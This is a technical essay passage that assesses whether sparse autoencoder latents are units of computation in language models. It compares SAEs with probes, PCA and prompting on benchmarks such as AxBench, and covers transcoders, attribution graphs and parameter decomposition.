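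| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | train a classifier on the activations | the information is present |
| Ablation | set a latent to zero or to its average | the model's output on these inputs depends on something along this direction |
| Patching | copy a latent's value from another input | the difference between the two inputs along this direction affects the output |
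| Steering | add a multiple of the direction, often a large one | the direction can push the output a certain way |

Ablation, patching and steering all test whether changing a latent has an effect, but each can mislead about whether the model uses that latent. Ablation exaggerated the importance of GPT-2 latents whose sideways parts normally cancel, and patching can produce an effect through a pathway that is otherwise dormant. Steering often pushes activations to values they never reach on ordinary text. Evidence that the model uses a latent has to come from how later layers respond to it, as with the attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the weights and the edits supported the same mechanism.

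### Swapping names in a sentence

In the 2023 patching test described earlier, Cunningham and colleagues edited Pythia-410M's layer 11 activations on one sentence towards those on a copy with a different name:

x′ = x + Σ (z̄ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ

Here zⱼ and z̄ⱼ are the coefficients of latent j on the original and changed sentences, and the sum covers only the latents selected for editing. A search algorithm ranked the latents, and separately the principal components, by how far each edit moved the model's predictions towards those for the changed sentence.

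The sparse dictionaries needed fewer edits than PCA and changed the activations less. At the time, this was some of the best evidence that latents do more than summarise activations. It is good evidence that the latents have an effect, but needing fewer edits doesn't show that they are units of computation.

The number of edits depends on how the dictionary lines up with the difference between the two inputs. In the two-source example, replacing a₁ with a₂ takes two edits in source coordinates, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but only one in principal coordinates, from (0.89, 0.45) to (0.89, −0.45). PCA would therefore do better on this test even though its axes are wrong. With names, the SAE probably did better because it had latents for particular names. It could have had them whether or not later layers used each name as a separate variable, just as an SAE could have a giraffe latent in a model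 that uses only furriness and neck length.

A fairer test starts from what the model is known to do. Earlier research on GPT-2 Small traced how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Some attention heads detect which name occurs twice and where, and others then copy the remaining name. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a dictionary from the three attributes in this account: the recipient, the repeated name and the order of the names. For example, the vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation on sentences where Mary is the recipient minus the average over all sentences.

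These supervised vectors show how well a dictionary can do when its makers know which attributes matter. Some newer types of SAE could edit the attributes about as well. This supports premise 5 better than a count of edits does, because the attributes came from an independent study of the circuit. However, these SAEs were trained on sentences from this one task. An SAE trained on general text has to divide its latents among everything the model does.

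### SAEs against simpler methods

If latents are the variables a model uses, they should be good tools for detecting and controlling what it does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts per layer. For detection, each method had to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. For steering, each method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

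The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection score is the chance that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
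| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference of means, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, beat the SAE at both detection and steering. The concepts came from the labels of the SAE's own latents, so each concept had a latent meant to match it. Choosing each latent using labelled examples rather than by its label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the gap in detection came from bad labels, not the dictionary. But it didn't improve steering, which suggests that the latent that best detects a concept is often not the one that best produces it.

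The PCA baseline used the first principal component of the activations on texts with the concept. Centring these activations removes their average, which would contain most of what the texts share, so the component describes how the texts differ. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference when they included texts without the concept, but even then the direction of greatest variance may not correspond to the concept. The result therefore shows that the first component is a poor steering vector, but it doesn't show that PCA misses the concept. Word counts did nearly as well as the best methods at detection, so the detection test is also a weak test of whether a method captures anything deeper than vocabulary.

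Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested detection more thoroughly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they selected whichever of several methods did best on validation data. The baselines included logistic regression on the activations and on their leading principal components. When they added SAE latents from Gemma 2 9B to the options, the latents were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs didn't help when examples were scarce, one answer was rare or some labels were wrong, although a dictionary of real concepts ought to be most useful in these conditions.

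One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. The latent did not activate on the French phrase, so it apparently represented the English words rather than the kind of room.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B and tested them partly on jailbreaks they hadn't seen in training. A linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. In March 2025, the team announced that it would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing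 these results and similar ones from other groups.

### What the failures say about the latents

These results are strong evidence against using SAEs by default to detect or steer known concepts, but weaker evidence against premise 5. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, in which case the linear probe combines many concepts and the SAE may be working as intended.

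Sam Marks, who has worked on circuits made of SAE latents, went further in the comments on their post, arguing that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly into understandable latents might not give classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. Another commenter suggested that a model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the one in the test data. A latent for the model's concept would then score lower on the test than a probe trained on the testers' concept, even though the latent would describe the model better.

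Both objections seem right, but they don't account for one of DeepMind's results. Linear probes trained on SAE reconstructions also did significantly worse on new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations. These probes could use any direction, so the gap came from relevant information the SAE had discarded, not from the sparsity of the classifier.

### Choosing better latents to steer with

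The reply to *AxBench* with the most experimental support is that it steered with the wrong latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each latent two scores, one for how well it captures a pattern in the input and one for whether it has an understandable effect on the output. Few latents score high on both. Excluding latents with little effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold, which made SAEs competitive with supervised methods.

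In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared their description scores with their steering scores. The rank correlation was 0.298, so in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the one with the better descriptions also steers better. Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved by about half over the selection method of Arad and colleagues, but steering scores no longer correlated with interpretability. This is a problem for the strongest claim, because describable latents that are also the model's variables should be good to steer with.

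In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attribute poor steering with latents to the labels. They matched Gemma 2 9B latents with the topic tags that users put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches in each forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. Testing the latents' effects on the output added surprisingly little, so labels based on people's tags were already a fairly good guide to what a latent does.

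The setup of the comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen selected topics for which the SAE had a good latent and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. They took the LoRA score from *AxBench*, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new topics than on those in *AxBench*, probably because the new labels were simpler, and LoRA might have done so too. Their study does provide evidence of an effect, since it shows that many latents can produce what a good label describes.

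In August 2026, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reported that selecting the latents with the highest statistical scores was still not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions were close to that of a trained probe tended to work about equally well, and adding these neighbours could improve on the usual selection. We would expect this if training had split one concept among several latents. As of late 2026, well-chosen latents steer far better than the first *AxBench* results suggested, but prompting still works better in these comparisons.

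### Finding concepts nobody asked for

Another reply, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* by Peng, Movva and colleagues, accepts the negative results but questions the choice of tasks. Steering and detection both start from a concept that someone has already named. SAEs have little advantage there, because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, and companies already train their models to follow prompts. But SAEs can produce a list of concepts that nobody has thought of, which a steering vector or a probe can't do. For example, researchers have used SAEs to find which concepts in a headline predict how many people click on it.

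DeepMind's experience partly supports this. Its researchers used SAE latents to quickly find that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But simpler methods can sometimes find the same patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to find that AI-written texts in one dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, then found that ordinary logistic regression detected the same difference.

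The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains most of the mixed record, but accepting it means giving up some of the original ambition. Marks agreed that SAEs are closer to clustering algorithms than to a method for finding a model's "true representational directions". A good cluster can suggest a hypothesis about a model even if the model doesn't compute with it.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

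Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the model's output, which would not happen if the model computed only with the latents. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so the loss rose by ln(40/25), or about 0.47. The typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell from 4% to 2.5%.

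Researchers often report this damage as the share of the loss recovered:

(L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original)

Here L_ablated is the loss after the activations are removed. This measure can make serious damage look small. If removing the activations had raised the Pythia model's loss from 3.22 to 10, the SAE would have recovered 93% of that increase, even though using the SAE raised perplexity by 60%.

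Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared the loss with that of a weaker model in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), using an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. When GPT-4 ran on the SAE's reconstructions of its activations, its loss was about that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. This is a large drop in performance for a method meant to list everything a model represents, even though most of the model's abilities presumably survive.

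Steering experiments don't reveal this problem, because they usually keep the part of the activation that the SAE missed. Jørgensen and Hansen, for instance, set one coefficient to a value α, compute the new reconstruction, and add back the original error x − x̂. The result simplifies to

x + (α − z_f)d_f

where z_f and d_f are the latent's original coefficient and its direction. All the other latents have dropped out of the formula. Successful steering is therefore evidence about one direction, and says nothing about whether the rest of the dictionary is complete or correct.

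Makelov and colleagues tested whether the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct matters for a task. In one test, they ran GPT-2 on the reconstructions alone to see whether it could still choose the right name. In another, they kept only the average activation and the reconstruction error. If the model can still do the task in this second test, the error must contain information that the dictionary should have captured. Together, the two tests are more informative than a single figure for variance explained, because they measure whether the dictionary captures the information that a particular computation needs.

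### One set of activations, two models

A more basic objection is that an SAE is trained only on activations, not on the weights that use them. Imagine two models that are identical up to layer 10 and different afterwards. They have the same activations at layer 10, so training with the same seed would produce the same SAE. If the first model's later layers use the two sources a₁ and a₂ separately, and the second model's use their sum and difference, the same latents would be units of computation in one model and not in the other. No property of the SAE, such as its reconstruction error or its stability across seeds, could distinguish the two models.

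The objection applies only to how an SAE is trained, since tests such as patching and steering do run the later layers. It also doesn't show that latents are usually wrong. Training shapes all of a model's layers together, so the early layers may well arrange information in the form that later layers need. But SAE training doesn't guarantee that the latents fit the later computation, so the fit needs checking. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* strengthens the case for checking, because it showed that SAEs can get similar automated interpretability scores on trained networks and on networks with random weights.

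Cunningham and colleagues suggested two remedies in 2023: training the SAE to preserve the model's output instead of its activations, and using information about the model's weights or about latents in neighbouring layers. Later methods have developed both ideas, mostly by decomposing the steps between activations.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder looks like an SAE, but instead of reproducing an activation, it takes the input x of one of the model's layers and predicts that layer's output y:

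z = ReLU(Ex + c)

ŷ = b + Dz

Training minimizes ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty. In a language model, the layer is usually an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Each latent stands for a step in the layer's computation. When the encoder detects a certain pattern in the input, the decoder adds a certain vector to the output. If two models' MLPs transformed the same activations differently, their transcoders would differ too.

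Transcoders also make it easy to trace influence between layers. Language models add the output of each layer to a running total that later layers read. If latent i in an early layer writes zᵢdᵢ, its direct contribution to the input of latent j in a later layer is

zᵢ(eⱼᵀdᵢ)

where eⱼ is the row of the encoder that reads latent j. The coefficient zᵢ depends on the text, but eⱼᵀdᵢ is fixed. With zᵢ = 2 and eⱼᵀdᵢ = 0.6, latent i contributes 1.2. If latent j needs an input of 1 to become active, latent i can activate it alone.

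An attribution graph applies this calculation to one prompt, with latents as nodes and contributions as edges. Researchers at Anthropic built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Their version of a transcoder lets each latent write to all later layers. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed that latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

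This is better evidence than steering alone that the model uses these latents, because the graph predicted an intermediate step and the edit changed the answer as that step implied. Peng, Movva and colleagues count the same research among the clearest successes of sparse methods, because nobody had to specify in advance which concepts the model would represent.

Attribution graphs still have serious limits. Anthropic's team said that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. The graphs contain error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to predict, and these can hide an important step. The graphs also take the attention pattern (which tokens each head attends to) as given, so they show what a head copies but not why it attends to those tokens. For example, they leave out how the line-break heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku compare a character count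 with a line width. The full graphs are enormous, so researchers prune them and group similar latents by hand.

A transcoder learns from examples of a layer's inputs and outputs, not directly from its weights, so it can reproduce the outputs by a different computation. If an MLP processes colour and shape separately, the sparsity penalty can still favour a single "blue square" latent, as it did in an SAE. A transcoder can therefore be accurate on ordinary text but wrong about unusual combinations of features.

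### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights themselves. It writes them as a sum of simple parts and looks for a sum in which each input needs only a few parts. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed that the parts should add up to the original weights, that as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and that each part should be simple. A later version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), divides each weight matrix into parts of rank one:

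W = o₁r₁ᵀ + o₂r₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads one direction r and writes one direction o. A part counts as unnecessary for an input only if switching it off, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged.

This can rule out a latent that an SAE would include. Suppose a layer's activations always point along d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) or d₃ = (0, 1), and the next step applies the identity matrix, which leaves both coordinates unchanged. SAE training will favor three latents, one for each direction, because each activation then needs only one active latent.

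The weights don't allow three such parts. If d₂ had its own part that was unnecessary for d₁ and d₃, that part's reading direction r₂ would have to satisfy r₂ᵀd₁ = 0 and r₂ᵀd₃ = 0. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and a part with r₂ = 0 has no effect. Two parts are enough, one for each coordinate, and d₂ needs both. In general, if each kind of input has its own part and the output must be exactly right, there can't be more kinds of input than dimensions. An SAE doesn't have this limit, and could give each of a thousand animals its own latent even if the model represents them with 50 numbers.

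The example also shows that the inputs researchers test can influence which parts they find, even though looking at the weights narrows the possible answers. Parts that read d₁ and d₂ separately would work just as well, with both needed for d₃. If d₃ were rare, this choice would need fewer parts per input on average, even if later neurons read the two coordinates separately.

Braun and colleagues' method recovered five parts from the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, one for each feature, which matches how the network was built. But the method took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings, which was the main reason for the stochastic version. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), Christensen and Riggs extended that version to language models. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model that continues repeated sequences, and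 found parts of GPT-2 Small related to golf and basketball.

These results on small models are encouraging, but they identify only a few recognisable parts and are far from accounting for everything a model does. Transcoders face the same difficulties on larger models, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems in November 2026. Parameter decomposition addresses premise 5 more directly than sparse autoencoders and transcoders do, because its parts belong to the computation itself, but the other two methods have been tested on much larger models.
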